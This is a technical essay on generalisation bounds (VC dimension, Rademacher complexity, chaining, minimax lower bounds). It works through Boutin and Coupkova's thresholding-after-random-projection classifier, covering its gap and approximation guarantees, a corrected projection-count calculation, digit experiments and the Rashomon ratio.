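Affine classifiers, which predict 1 on one side of a hyperplane, have VC dimension d + 1 when there are d features. In the plane, lines can produce all eight labellings of any three points that are not on a line, but never all sixteen labellings of four points. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Otherwise, one point lies inside the triangle formed by the rest, or between two others on a line, and no line separates it from the rest. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no hyperplane can separate those groups. Of the 2^100 conceivable labellings of 100 points in the plane, the lemma allows at most 166,751, and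 lines achieve 9,902.

A polynomial of degree k in d features is an affine function of its monomials, so polynomial classifiers have VC dimension C(d+k, k). With ten features, this is 11 at degree 1, 66 at degree 2 and 286 at degree 3. Classifiers that assign one label to each of K fixed cells have VC dimension K.

In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this isn't a general rule. Bousquet mentions the family that predicts by the sign of sin(ax), as does Nagler's *Statistical Learning Theory*. This family has one parameter, a, but its VC dimension is infinite, because a high enough frequency can produce any labelling of suitably placed points. Functions like the sine make this possible. Nagler cites a result of Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum that if a classifier uses only ordinary arithmetic and comparisons, its VC dimension is at most of the order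 of the number of parameters times the number of operations.

### What the bound is worth for affine classifiers

Combining the 1971 bound with the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ √(8 (V ln(2eN/V) + ln(4/δ)) / N)

Affine classifiers on ten features have V = 11. With δ = 0.05 and 500 examples, the bound is 1.02, which is uninformative because two error rates can never differ by more than 1. With 100,000 examples the bound is 0.10, so a training error of 0.15 guarantees a risk below 0.25.

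Between those two sample sizes, the bound is not much more useful than at the first. With 1,000 examples it is 0.76, and a guarantee that the risk is at most 0.76 above the training error is useless when tossing a coin achieves a risk of 1/2. Few people would hesitate to fit eleven parameters to a thousand examples, so the bound is far too pessimistic here. The Sauer–Shelah lemma accounts for little of this, since using the exact number of labellings for hyperplanes lowers the bound for 500 examples only from 1.02 to 0.97. Most of the looseness comes from the ghost-sample step, which halves ε and so divides the exponent by four, and from treating all the labellings as if they had nothing in common.

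### Rademacher complexity

A tighter and more informative bound comes from going back to the thousand guessers. Keep the training points of the real problem, replace their labels by coin flips, and find the lowest training error in the family. No classifier can truly predict coin flips, so any shortfall below 1/2 measures how well the family fits pure noise. The Rademacher complexity turns this experiment into a number:

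Rad = 1 − 2 × (average lowest training error on coin-flip labels)

It is 0 for a single classifier and 1 for a family that can fit any labels. (The usual definition codes predictions and coin flips as −1 and 1 and takes the average, over the flips and the sample, of the highest correlation between the two. Nagler shows that for classifiers the two definitions agree.)

Whatever the real labels are, the largest amount by which any family member's risk exceeds its training error is, on average, at most Rad. Bach gives the full proof, which again uses a ghost sample. Risk is the average ghost error, so the average largest gap is at most the average of the largest difference between ghost error and training error. Swapping the i-th training example with the i-th ghost example doesn't change the distribution, so we can toss a coin for each i to decide whether to swap. The difference between the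 two errors then becomes a sum of terms with random signs, which is what the coin-flip experiment measures.

For a finite family of M classifiers, a lemma of Pascal Massart gives Rad ≤ √(2 ln M / N). Putting this into the definition and rearranging gives the formula for the best of M guessers. For an infinite family, S(N) can replace M here because the coin-flip experiment involves only the N training points.

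Changing one example changes G by at most 1/N, so McDiarmid's inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's, implies that G is unlikely to be far above its average. With probability at least 1 − δ, G ≤ Rad + √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)). For affine classifiers on ten features, with δ = 0.05 and the exact count of labellings, the two routes compare as follows.

| Training examples | 1971 bound on G | Rademacher bound on G |
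|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The second column is about half the first throughout. It also grows as the family gets richer. With 100,000 examples, the Rademacher bound is 0.05 for affine classifiers, 0.11 for degree-2 polynomials and 0.20 for degree-3 polynomials.

Unlike the VC dimension, the Rademacher complexity depends on how the features are distributed. In an extreme example of Nagler's, every object has the same features, so a classifier can only give every object the same label. The complexity is then at most 1/√N, however large the family is. The Rademacher complexity also bounds the average uniform gap from below, by Rad/4 − 1/√N, so the gap goes to zero exactly when Rad does.

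Repeating the coin-flip experiment on the training data gives an estimate of Rad, but each run requires finding the lowest training error, which is computationally intractable for many families, including affine classifiers in many dimensions. Nagler adds that cross-validation, which tests each classifier on examples withheld from training, gives much better estimates of the gap anyway, because it does not rely on a bound.

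Rademacher complexity can also measure flexibility without counting parameters. For linear scores β·x whose weight vector β has length at most B, it is at most B times the root-mean-square length of x, divided by √N. The number of features affects this bound only through the length of x. Similarly, the family of all weighted averages of decision trees has the same complexity as the family of single trees, which fits the experience that adding trees to a random forest does little harm. Both results concern scores before thresholding, so using them requires a loss that changes gradually with the score, unlike a count of mistakes.

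### Chaining removes the logarithm

The Sauer–Shelah lemma leads to a bound on Rad of √(2V ln(eN/V)/N). The ln N is an artefact of the union bound, which counts every labelling in full, even though most labellings differ from some other labelling on only a point or two and so fit the coin flips nearly equally well.

One way to use this is to pick a finite set of representatives, called a cover, such that every classifier in the family is within a distance ε of one of them, where distance measures how often two classifiers disagree. A coarse cover has few members but a large rounding error, while a fine cover has a small rounding error but many members. With a single cover, the best compromise still leaves a factor of ln N.

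Chaining uses many covers at once, each twice as fine as the one before. It reaches a classifier by starting from a crude representative and moving to a better one at each level. At level j the steps have length about 2^(−j), so the noise they can pick up shrinks in the same proportion, while the logarithm of the number of possible steps grows only like V × j. The total is then of the order of

√(V/N) × (the sum over j of 2^(−j) √j)

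and the sum is a finite constant that doesn't depend on N. This relies on a further fact, that for a family of VC dimension V the size of a cover depends on V and ε but not on the number of points. The result is a bound on Rad, and so on the average uniform gap, of a constant times √(V/N).

Chaining removes the logarithm, but the gain is theoretical, at least with textbook constants. In Nagler's version, the constant in front of √(V/N) is about 15, even ignoring lower-order terms, so the bound with the logarithm is smaller until N/V exceeds 10^48. Chaining still matters because it gives the right rate, √(V/N).

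### In the worst case the price is real

Upper bounds could all be too pessimistic, so they don't show that a cleverer method can't do better. Massart and Nédélec cite a lower bound showing that, whenever 2 ≤ V ≤ N, every learning method has some distribution on which its average estimation error is at least a constant times √(V/N).

Results of this kind use a distribution in which every object is one of V points that the family shatters, all equally likely. At each point, one label, chosen at random, is slightly more likely than the other. Since the family shatters the points, it contains the Bayes classifier, so all the excess error is estimation error.

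Suppose that V = 11, N = 1,100 and the likelier label at each point has probability 0.55. Each point then gets about 100 training labels, and the best method is to predict the majority label at each point. The majority label differs from the likelier one about 16% of the time, and each such mistake adds 0.10 to the error rate at that point, so the average estimation error is about 0.016. No method has a lower average over the random choices of the likelier label, so for every method at least one set of choices gives an average estimation error of about 0.016 or more.

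With four times as many examples, this problem becomes easy, but a harder one, with a probability of 0.525 instead of 0.55, has an error of 0.008. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the worst-case error, in line with the formula √(V/N). At N = 1,100 the Rademacher bound on the average estimation error is roughly 0.3, about twenty times the error in the example. The upper and lower bounds scale the same way with V and N, but they differ widely in size.

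These distributions are chosen to be difficult, with labels that are close to coin flips everywhere, and the distribution changes with N. With less noise, the excess error can fall faster than 1/√N, but it does not vanish even if the labels contain no noise. For noise-free labels, Devroye and Lugosi (1995) quote a result of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues that, in the worst case, a method needs at least (V − 1)/(32ε) examples to bring the risk below ε with 99% probability, provided that ε is at most 1/8. For a VC dimension of 1,001 and a risk of 0.01, that is 3,125 examples.

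The family of all classifiers has infinite VC dimension if the features can take infinitely many values, and its worst case does not improve with more training data. Nagler proves this with 2N equally likely objects whose labels are completely determined by their features. A training set of N examples covers at most half the objects. On the rest, each possible labelling is as consistent with the data as its opposite, so any method misclassifies half of them on average. Its risk is therefore at least 1/4 for some labelling, although the Bayes risk is zero. A family with finite VC dimension rules out most of those labellings in advance, which makes a guarantee possible.

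### The chosen classifier's gap can be much smaller

All the upper bounds above apply to the uniform gap G. The chosen classifier's generalisation gap is at most G, but it may be much smaller and need not grow with the family. Bousquet lists this among the weaknesses of the basic bounds: "Supremum is not what the algorithm chooses."

For the thousand guessers, the average generalisation gap and the uniform gap are nearly equal. All the risks are equal, so the classifier with the lowest training error is also the one whose risk is furthest above its training error. If we add one good classifier, with a risk of 0.10, its training error on 200 examples will be about 0.10, give or take 0.02. The best guesser's will be about 0.39, so empirical risk minimisation picks the good classifier practically every time. The average generalisation gap falls from 0.11 to 0, because the choice no longer depends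 on chance differences in training error. The uniform gap does not fall, because the guessers are all still in the family.

In Sutherland's polynomial regression on a single data set, the gap between test and training squared error also widens unevenly as the degree increases. The gap is 0.11 at degree 3, 3.01 at degree 9 and in the hundreds of thousands at degree 14, but it narrows from 0.69 to 0.58 between degrees 7 and 8. At degrees 0 and 1, the test error is lower than the training error.

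So it is a theorem that a more flexible family has a wider uniform gap, but only a tendency that the classifier actually chosen has a wider gap. The tendency is strong when many members of the family have similar risks and different training errors, because chance then decides which one is chosen. It is weak when the data quickly rule out most of the family. Nagler describes how to use this to bound the estimation error. If the method nearly always chooses a classifier in a small region around the best one, the uniform gap over that region is enough for the bound, and the region shrinks as data accumulate.

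For neural networks, the simplest bounds of this kind grow like the square root of the ratio of the number of parameters to N. Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so these bounds are far above 1, and therefore uninformative, even for networks that predict well.

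## Classifying by random projections and its two guarantees

For thresholding after projection onto n random lines, Boutin and Coupkova proved that the uniform gap stays below a bound that rises very slowly with n, and that the approximation error goes to zero as n and the polynomial degree k grow. However, the n that makes the gap bound attractive is far smaller than the n in the approximation proof.

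### The method step by step

Before Boutin and Coupkova's analysis, Yellamraju's Purdue University dissertation, *N-TARP*, proposed a random-projection method as a building block for analysing high-dimensional data, with or without class labels. The classifier that Boutin and Coupkova study works as follows.

1. Replace the d features of each example by all their monomials up to degree k, including the constant 1. There are D = C(d+k, k) of these. With two features and k = 2, they are 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂².
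2. Draw a direction at random, uniformly from the unit sphere in D dimensions, and project the expanded examples on it. Each example becomes a single number.
3. Sort the N numbers and find the cut that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, trying class 1 on either side.
4. Do this for n directions and keep the direction and cut with the lowest training error.

One pass through the sorted list finds the best cut, because moving the cut past an example changes the number of mistakes by one. The n directions don't depend on one another, so a computer can process them in parallel.

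With k = 1 the classifier is affine and its boundary is a hyperplane. With a higher k the boundary is the set where a polynomial of degree k equals zero. In both cases, the training data determine only the cut and the choice among n directions, whereas logistic regression fits the direction to the data.

Boutin and Coupkova compare the method to a neural network with one hidden layer of n hard-threshold units whose incoming weights are random. The networks in Cybenko's theorem sum their units' outputs, which lets the boundary bend, but this method keeps one unit and discards the rest. At k = 1 the boundary is therefore flat however large n is, and only a higher degree can curve it.

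### At most 2nN labellings

Projecting the N training points onto a direction orders them along a line, and cutting that line can produce 2N labellings. With n directions, the family produces at most 2nN. Counting directly gives a much tighter bound than the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Cuts on a line, with either side labelled positive, have a VC dimension of 2, so the lemma gives a bound of 5,051 labellings for 100 points, but a single direction produces only 200.

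The 1971 bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis needs the count on 2N points, which is at most 4nN. Substituting it gives

P(G > ε) ≤ 16nN exp(−ε²N/8)

and so, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ √((8/N) ln(16nN/δ))

The directions are random, so the family is random too, but the count holds for every possible set of directions. The only requirement is that the directions are drawn without looking at the training examples. The bound makes no assumption about how the features or the classes are distributed.

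The average of G has a smaller bound, which comes from the ghost-sample swap and Massart's lemma. The M in the lemma is 8nN here, because each of the 4nN labellings can deviate upwards or downwards, so

E[G] ≤ √(2 ln(8nN) / N)

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.1 the two bounds are:

| Projections n | Bound on G with 90% probability | Bound on the average of G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.056 |
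| 10,000 | 0.137 | 0.064 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.150 | 0.071 |

Multiplying the number of candidate projections, n, by a million raises either bound by less than half, because n enters only through ln n. The logarithm in the 90% bound is the sum of ln n and ln(16N/δ), and the second term is 14.3 at this sample size. The first term is 4.6 for a hundred projections and 9.2 for ten thousand, and taking the square root of the sum makes the relative increase smaller still.

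The bound does not depend on the degree k. Expanding the features changes the order in which a direction arranges the points, but a threshold can still label N points on a line in at most 2N ways, however many features there are. The VC dimension of the family is small for the same reason. Shattering V points takes 2^V labellings, and n directions produce at most 2nV, so with n = 10,000 the VC dimension is at most 18 for any k. By comparison, the family of all degree-3 polynomial classifiers on ten features has a VC dimension of 286.

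### Chaining gives the rate, at a price

The labellings from one direction also have a very simple structure. Moving the cut past one example changes one label, so the labellings form a chain in which neighbours differ at a single point. A cover that puts every labelling within a distance s of a representative needs only about 1/s members per chain, whatever N is, and so about n/s for n directions. Putting these numbers into the chaining argument, Boutin and Coupkova obtain

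E[G] ≤ (24/√N)(√(ln n) + 1.66)

The ln N has gone, and √(ln n) takes the place that √V has in the general bound.

The chaining bound is useless in practice. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 projections, its value is 1.13, while the bound with the logarithm gives 0.064. Even for a single projection, the chaining bound is smaller only when N exceeds 10^343.

Boutin and Coupkova use it to compare the method with families of known VC dimension as N goes to infinity. By that measure, about 10,500 projections are equivalent to a VC dimension of 3 and about 280 million to a VC dimension of 5. The exact equivalences mean little because they come from comparing two upper bounds with large constants. The logarithmic relation between n and V is sound, though, since the counting argument above gives it without any constants.

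### Comparison with affine classifiers

The method returns only classifiers that are affine in the expanded features, so its uniform gap is never wider than that of all affine classifiers on those features. The bounds suggest how much narrower it may be. For ten features, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.1, the 1971 bound for affine classifiers is 0.28 at degree 1, 0.60 at degree 2 and 1.10 at degree 3. For 10,000 random projections it is 0.14 at every degree. A bound based on Rademacher complexity roughly halves the figures at degree 1, to 0.14 for affine classifiers and 0.07 for the projections, so the projections' advantage isn't just due to the looseness of the 1971 bound.

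With enough projections the advantage disappears, because 4nN exceeds the number of labellings that the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows affine classifiers. For ten features and 10,000 examples this happens at about n = 10^36 projections, but for two features and 1,000 examples it takes only 1.5 million. Boutin and Coupkova list that last figure under three features, but their formula gives it for two. Once 4nN exceeds the affine limit, the affine bound still applies and can be used instead.

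The direct count is also too high before that point, because different directions often produce the same labelling. Lines can label 100 points in the plane in 9,902 ways, and 2nN exceeds this total once n reaches 50.

### Some direction lands near the Bayes direction

A small generalisation gap is of little use if all the candidates classify poorly. Suppose first that the Bayes classifier f* is affine, so its boundary is a hyperplane and k = 1 is enough. For any small patch of the sphere around the direction perpendicular to that hyperplane, a random direction has a small but nonzero probability p of falling in the patch. All n directions miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. So with enough projections, at least one is almost certainly as close to the Bayes direction as desired.

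A hyperplane close in direction to the Bayes boundary must also be shown to have a risk close to the Bayes risk. Two hyperplanes at a small angle classify objects differently only in the thin wedges between them. Boutin and Coupkova bound the excess error by the volume of these wedges, inside a bounded region, times the highest value of the class densities. For example, suppose that the features are spread equally in all directions around the origin, that the Bayes boundary passes through the origin, and that the more likely class has probability 0.9 everywhere. If the boundary is tilted about the origin by φ degrees, the wedges contain a share φ/180 of the objects, and the probability of error there rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A tilt of ten degrees therefore gives an excess error of about 0.044.

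How many projections does it take to get within ten degrees? To have at least one hit with probability 1 − δ, n has to be at least ln δ / ln(1 − p). Either of two opposite directions will do, since the cut works in both orientations. For δ = 0.1:

| Features d | Share of random directions within 10° | Projections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 9 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 66 | 151 |
| 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 6,700 |
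| 10 | 1 in 27 million | 61 million |

The share of good directions falls roughly as the permitted angle to the power d − 1, so each extra feature makes a good direction many times rarer. With ten features, halving the permitted angle makes a good direction about 500 times rarer. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, use the same formula for n, but their p is the share of classifiers in a family whose loss is close to the lowest.

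### Curved boundaries

Suppose instead that objects inside a circle around the origin usually belong to class 0 and objects outside it to class 1. No straight line comes close to this boundary, but at degree 2 the Bayes classifier is the sign of x₁² + x₂² minus a constant. In the space of the five non-constant monomials, this classifier projects onto the direction with equal weight on the two squares and none on the other three. About one random direction in 2,900 lies within ten degrees of it. Such a direction gives a slightly stretched, slightly off-centre circle as the boundary, and the method sets its size by choosing the cut.

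For a general f*, the proof uses Lusin's theorem and the Stone–Weierstrass theorem to find a polynomial with the same sign as f* outside a set of tiny volume. Multiplying a polynomial by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so its coefficients can be rescaled to length 1, which makes them a point on the unit sphere in D dimensions. Suppose a random direction differs from that point by at most τ in every coordinate, and take its coordinates as the coefficients of a second polynomial. On a bounded region, the two polynomials then differ by at most τ times the sum of the absolute values of the monomials. If this difference is small enough, the random polynomial has the same sign as the first one outside the tiny set. The method does at least as well as the random polynomial because it optimises the constant term instead of using a random one.

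For any tolerance, we can therefore choose a degree k, and then a number n that depends on k, such that with high probability some classifier in the family has an excess error below the tolerance. Raising k without raising n makes the good directions rarer and can make the method perform worse.

### How many projections the proof requires

Boutin and Coupkova also calculate an n that is large enough for this argument. The calculation in the May 2023 version of their paper contains a slip, and its results don't match the accompanying table. They published a retitled revision in September 2024.

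The proof requires the random direction to lie within 1/(4D) of the target, under the simplifying assumptions below.

Two points on a unit sphere separated by an angle φ are 2 sin(φ/2) apart, so the angle must be at most 2 arcsin(1/(8D)). The proof mistakenly uses φ/4 instead of φ/2, which doubles the permitted angle and makes a hit about 2^(D−1) times as likely. The printed formula therefore understates n by about that factor.

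The next table lists the recomputed values of n for k = 1 (where D = d + 1) and δ = 0.1. The last two columns give the 90% bounds on the uniform gap for 10,000 examples.

| Features d | n in the paper's table | n from the printed formula | n with the correct angle | Gap bound at the correct n | Affine gap bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 165 | 662 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 3,278 | 1.7 million | 54 million | 0.16 | 0.22 |
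| 10 | 47 million | 2.5 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Part of the excess comes from counting the constant feature as a dimension. This feature shifts every projection by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of the points. Without it, the printed formula's result for ten features drops to 4.6 × 10^12, still about 100,000 times the tabulated figure.

Errors of this size have little effect on the bound on the gap, because it depends on n only through ln n. At ten features the bound is 0.16 with the tabulated n, 0.19 with the printed formula and 0.21 with the correct angle. All three are below the affine bound of 0.28, although the advantage shrinks from 0.12 to 0.07. But running the method with 2.5 × 10^17 projections would take about 8,000 years at a million projections a second.

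The simplifying assumptions are that the data lie in a region of diameter 1 and the target polynomial has a coefficient vector of length 1 before rescaling. A function that has to change sign quickly needs a longer vector, which shrinks the permitted distance in proportion. For example, a linear function that rises from −1 to 1 across a strip of width 0.1 has a slope of 20. At ten features, this multiplies the required n by 20^10, or about 10^13, and the gap bound becomes 0.26, close to the affine bound of 0.28.

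However, the proof's condition is much stricter than the method needs. The random classifier must agree with the target at every point outside the strip, which with ten features limits the tilt to 1.3 degrees. In the example with the tilted boundary, 47 million projections give a 90% chance of a tilt of about ten degrees or less and an excess error below 0.05. Boutin and Coupkova call their bound on n overly conservative.

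Higher degrees change the comparison more than any of these corrections. The permitted angle is about 1/(4D), so the share of good directions is roughly (1/(4D))^(D−1), and

ln n ≈ D ln D

up to smaller terms. For ten features, degree 2 gives D = 66 and an n of about 10^159. The gap bound at that n is 0.55, against 0.60 for affine classifiers on the same monomials. At degree 3, D is 286 and the projection bound is 1.27, which is worse than the affine bound of 1.10, though neither is informative. With 10,000 examples the two are equal at about 110 expanded features, slightly above √N.

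So the bounds do not establish that the method can match the best polynomial classifier while keeping a much narrower gap. The gap bound is good for a practical n, but the approximation theorem gives no assurance about the risk until n is so large that most of the gap bound's advantage is gone. The method can still do well with a modest n on data with many good directions.

### Training error can also reach zero

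Boutin and Coupkova prove a similar result for a fixed training set. If no two examples have the same features, there is a degree k at which the method's training error goes to zero in probability as the number of projections n grows. To prove this, they draw a small ball around each training point and take a continuous function that equals 1 on the balls of one class and −1 on those of the other. Some polynomial stays within 1/4 of that function, so it labels every training point correctly. With enough projections, a random polynomial comes close enough to this polynomial to label every point correctly too.

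This holds even if the labels are pure noise. That is consistent with the small gap bound because fitting noise perfectly takes a very large number of projections. On N examples, n projections can produce at most 2nN of the 2^N possible labellings, so they fit coin-flip labels exactly with probability at most 2nN/2^N. For 100 examples, a 50% chance of a perfect fit therefore requires at least 3 × 10^27 projections, whatever the degree. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 projections, the lowest training error on coin-flip labels averages at least 0.469, compared with 0.5 for a single guess.

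Real labels can be much easier to fit. If two classes lie far apart, many directions separate them, and a few projections may bring the training error to zero without fitting any noise.

### What consistency requires

The method can therefore approach two different classifiers. If k is high enough and n grows while the training set stays fixed, it eventually interpolates the data, including the noise. If someone knew the true distribution and chose the projection and cut with the lowest risk, it would approach the Bayes classifier as n and k grow. Boutin and Coupkova describe the two limits as "seemingly in conflict" and point out that they come from minimising different errors.

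For the risk of the chosen classifier to approach the Bayes risk whatever the shape of the boundary, three conditions must hold as N grows. The degree k must go to infinity, so that polynomials can follow the boundary. The number of projections n must grow fast enough to find a good polynomial among the many bad ones. By the proof above, it is enough that ln n grows faster than D ln D, once the features are rescaled so that their absolute values sum to at most 1. Finally, (ln n)/N must go to zero, so that the bound on the gap does too. Both n = N² and n = e^√N satisfy this last condition, but n = e^N does not.

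If k stays fixed, the family always lies within the polynomial classifiers of degree k. These have a finite VC dimension, so the uniform gap goes to zero even if (ln n)/N does not. The excess error levels off at the approximation error of the best polynomial of that degree.

When k grows, the conditions together require D ln D to grow more slowly than N. For ten features and large k, D is roughly proportional to k^10, so doubling the degree requires more than a thousand times as many examples.

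## How many projections to use

The consistency conditions specify how fast the number of projections n should grow with the sample size N, but not which n to use for a given N. A larger n improves the best available direction but widens the uniform gap. An example with a known distribution shows how large each effect is.

### Two Gaussian classes in ten dimensions

Suppose ten features are independent within each class and normally distributed with variance 1. Their mean vector is μ in class 1 and −μ in class 0, where μ has length 1.5, and the classes are equally common. The Bayes boundary is the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to μ, and the Bayes risk is Φ(−1.5) = 0.067, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

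On a line at an angle θ to μ, the class means land at ±1.5 cos θ and the variance stays 1. The best cut lies midway between the means, so the risk is

Φ(−1.5 |cos θ|)

The risk is 0.067 if the line is parallel to μ and 1/2 if it is perpendicular. Most random directions in ten dimensions are nearly perpendicular to μ. The median direction is 77 degrees away from it and gives a risk of 0.37.

The best of n directions is better, and the table gives its median risk. The last two columns add its excess error to twice the bound on the average uniform gap, √(2 ln(8nN)/N), because the estimation error is at most twice the uniform gap. (Adding a median to an average gives only a rough guide.)

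| Projections n | Risk of the best direction | Its excess error | Excess + 2 × gap bound, N = 200 | Excess + 2 × gap bound, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.299 | 0.84 | 0.394 |
| 10 | 0.196 | 0.129 | 0.75 | 0.234 |
| 30 | 0.156 | 0.089 | 0.75 | 0.198 |
| 100 | 0.128 | 0.061 | 0.75 | 0.174 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.032 | 0.79 | 0.152 |
| 10,000 | 0.084 | 0.018 | 0.83 | 0.146 |
| 100,000 | 0.077 | 0.010 | 0.88 | 0.145 |
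| 1,000,000 | 0.073 | 0.006 | 0.93 | 0.148 |

With 200 examples, the total is lowest near n = 30, but its value there, 0.75, is useless as a guarantee because tossing a coin has an excess error of only 0.43. With 10,000 examples, the lowest total is 0.145, at about 40,000 projections, and the curve is so flat that any n from ten thousand to a million comes within 0.003 of it. At this minimum the rates of change of the two terms balance, although the gap term is 0.13 and the excess error of the best direction is only 0.012.

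The n that minimises the bound also depends on how loose the bound is. A guarantee for a single training set must include the uniform gap twice. A bound on the average over training sets needs it only once, because the training error of the best classifier in the family is an unbiased estimate of its risk. Including it once moves the minimum from 30 to about 300 projections for N = 200, and from 40,000 to about a million for N = 10,000. The data and the method are the same in both cases, so minimising the bound is a poor way to set n.

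The values in the third column fall slowly. For small angles the excess error is proportional to θ², while the share of directions within θ of μ is proportional to θ⁹. The excess error of the best direction therefore shrinks like n^(−2/9), and each tenfold increase in n eventually reduces it by about 40%. With d features the exponent is −2/(d − 1).

Fitting the direction to the data does much better here than searching at random. Linear discriminant analysis estimates the class means and a common covariance matrix, and derives a hyperplane from them. Its excess error on this problem is about 0.007 for 200 examples, according to a formula of Bradley Efron's quoted in *Random-projection ensemble classification* (Cannings and Samworth, 2015). A random search needs about half a million projections to find a direction that good, even if the true risk of each is known. For 10,000 examples the formula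 gives 0.00014, and a random search would need about 16 trillion projections. The comparison slightly favours linear discriminant analysis, because its assumption of Gaussian classes with equal covariances is true here.

### Experiments: the smallest gap and the worst test error

Boutin and Coupkova compared their method with classifiers that fit the direction. Their synthetic data had 65 features, each 0 or 1 at random with a probability that depended on the class, and one of the two versions had a little added Gaussian noise. They started with two identical classes and changed one class's probabilities in steps, giving twenty settings. At each setting they drew 200 training and 2,000 test examples, and repeated this five times. They ran random projection with n = 10,000, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (which looks for a hyperplane with a wide margin) and a support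 vector machine with a Gaussian kernel (whose boundary can bend).

The gap between test and training error never exceeded 0.15 for random projection, but it reached 0.25 for the two linear methods and more than 0.40 for the Gaussian kernel. The random projection result agrees with the counting argument. 10,000 projections produce at most four million labellings of 200 points, so on pure noise the lowest training error averages at least 0.305 and the gap averages at most 0.195.

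These results cover only the generalisation gap, because Boutin and Coupkova did not plot the test errors. Where the two classes are identical, each point is equally likely to have either label, so a narrower gap does not improve predictions.

For the handwritten digits they did report test errors. The data are 1,797 images of 8 × 8 pixels, which gives 64 features. The three tasks were to tell even digits from odd ones, digits up to 4 from larger ones, and zeros from ones. They trained on 200 images with n = 20,000 in the first two tasks, and on 100 images with n = 2,000 in the third. They averaged the errors over ten random splits of the data.

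| Task | Method | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | Logistic regression | 0.024 | 0.11 | 0.089 |
| | Linear support vector machine | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.133 |
| | Random projection | 0.163 | 0.21 | 0.043 |
| Small or large | Logistic regression | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| | Linear support vector machine | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| | Random projection | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
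| Zero or one | Logistic regression | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Linear support vector machine | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Random projection | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On even against odd, random projection has the smallest gap of the three classifiers but by far the highest test error, nearly twice that of logistic regression. Its gap is 0.046 smaller than logistic regression's, but its training error is 0.139 higher. The Bayes risk is the same for both, so its excess error is 0.093 larger. Choosing the classifier with the smallest gap would therefore have selected the worst one. On zeros against ones, random projection has the largest gap and the highest test error, so a small gap isn't a reliable sign of a bad classifier either.

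The results for small against large digits look like results on shuffled labels. No method beat guessing by more than a percentage point, although a linear rule separates even from odd digits on the same images with 11% error. The training errors of 0.27 and 0.36, with test errors near 1/2, are also close to those in the synthetic experiment with indistinguishable classes. I would not conclude from these results that a linear classifier cannot do the task.

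Boutin and Coupkova argue that a small gap is a sign of robustness, because when there is no test set, the training error is the only estimate available, and a small gap makes it easier to trust. The even-or-odd results give this some support, since random projection's training error understates its test error by about a fifth, compared with about four fifths for logistic regression. However, random projection also has the higher test error.

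The theory also could not have guaranteed a gap this small in advance. With 200 examples and 20,000 projections, the 90% bound on the uniform gap is 0.9, about twenty times the measured gap. For the linear methods, the bound is 2.7. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 84,000 examples for random projection and 2.6 million for a linear classifier on 64 features. Random projection therefore needs about a thirtieth as many examples to reach the same bound, but the digits experiment has far fewer than either number.

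The geometry explains the high training error. In 64 dimensions, the closest of 20,000 random directions to a given target is typically still 61 degrees away. The method therefore has practically no chance of doing well unless many directions separate the classes well enough.

### The Rashomon ratio

Coupkova and Boutin quantify that condition with the Rashomon ratio. The Rashomon set of a family contains every classifier whose risk is within a tolerance γ of the lowest in the family. Leo Breiman introduced the name, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to the set. For an infinite family, it is the probability that a randomly drawn classifier belongs to the set, so it depends on the distribution from which classifiers are drawn.

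The earlier formula for drawing a good direction also applies here, with the ratio as p. At least one of n independent draws is in the set with probability 1 − δ once n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), which is roughly ln(1/δ)/p for small p. (Here n is the number of draws and N the number of examples. Coupkova and Boutin use the letters the other way round.) They also give a bound for when the method picks the draw with the lowest training error. If one of the draws is in the set, then with probability 1 − δ that error is at most the lowest risk in the whole family plus γ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.048.

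The main example has two Gaussian classes with variance 1 and a single feature, so a classifier is a threshold on that feature. When the means were 5 apart, 58% of 1,000 randomly drawn classifiers had a risk within 0.05 of the Bayes risk. With 98% confidence, the true proportion is at least 53%, and seven draws are then enough for a 99% chance of getting at least one such classifier.

The number of features and the distance between the classes both change this figure greatly. The ratio is 1 when the class means coincide, because every classifier is then equally useless, and it approaches 1 again when the means are very far apart, because almost any direction separates them. Between these extremes it has a minimum, which in Coupkova and Boutin's simulations was about 0.36 for one feature, 0.18 for two and 0.001 for ten. The estimate for ten features is based on one classifier out of a thousand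 draws.

Their draws choose both the direction and the cut at random. Thresholding after random projection optimises the cut instead, and the ratio can then be computed exactly for the ten-feature example above. With a tolerance of 0.05 the ratio is 0.0035, so about 1,300 projections give a 99% chance that at least one is within the tolerance. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 raises that number to about 17,000. If μ had length 5 instead of 1.5, about a third of all directions would be within 0.05 of the Bayes risk, and twelve projections would be enough for the same 99% chance.

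The right number of projections depends more on the problem than on the method, and the problem's ratio is unknown in practice. Coupkova and Boutin propose to estimate it by drawing classifiers at random and counting how many do well. This works when the ratio is large. When it is small, the estimate is useful only after several good classifiers have turned up, and the search needed only one. The ratio therefore helps more to explain why a random search succeeded than to decide beforehand how long to search.

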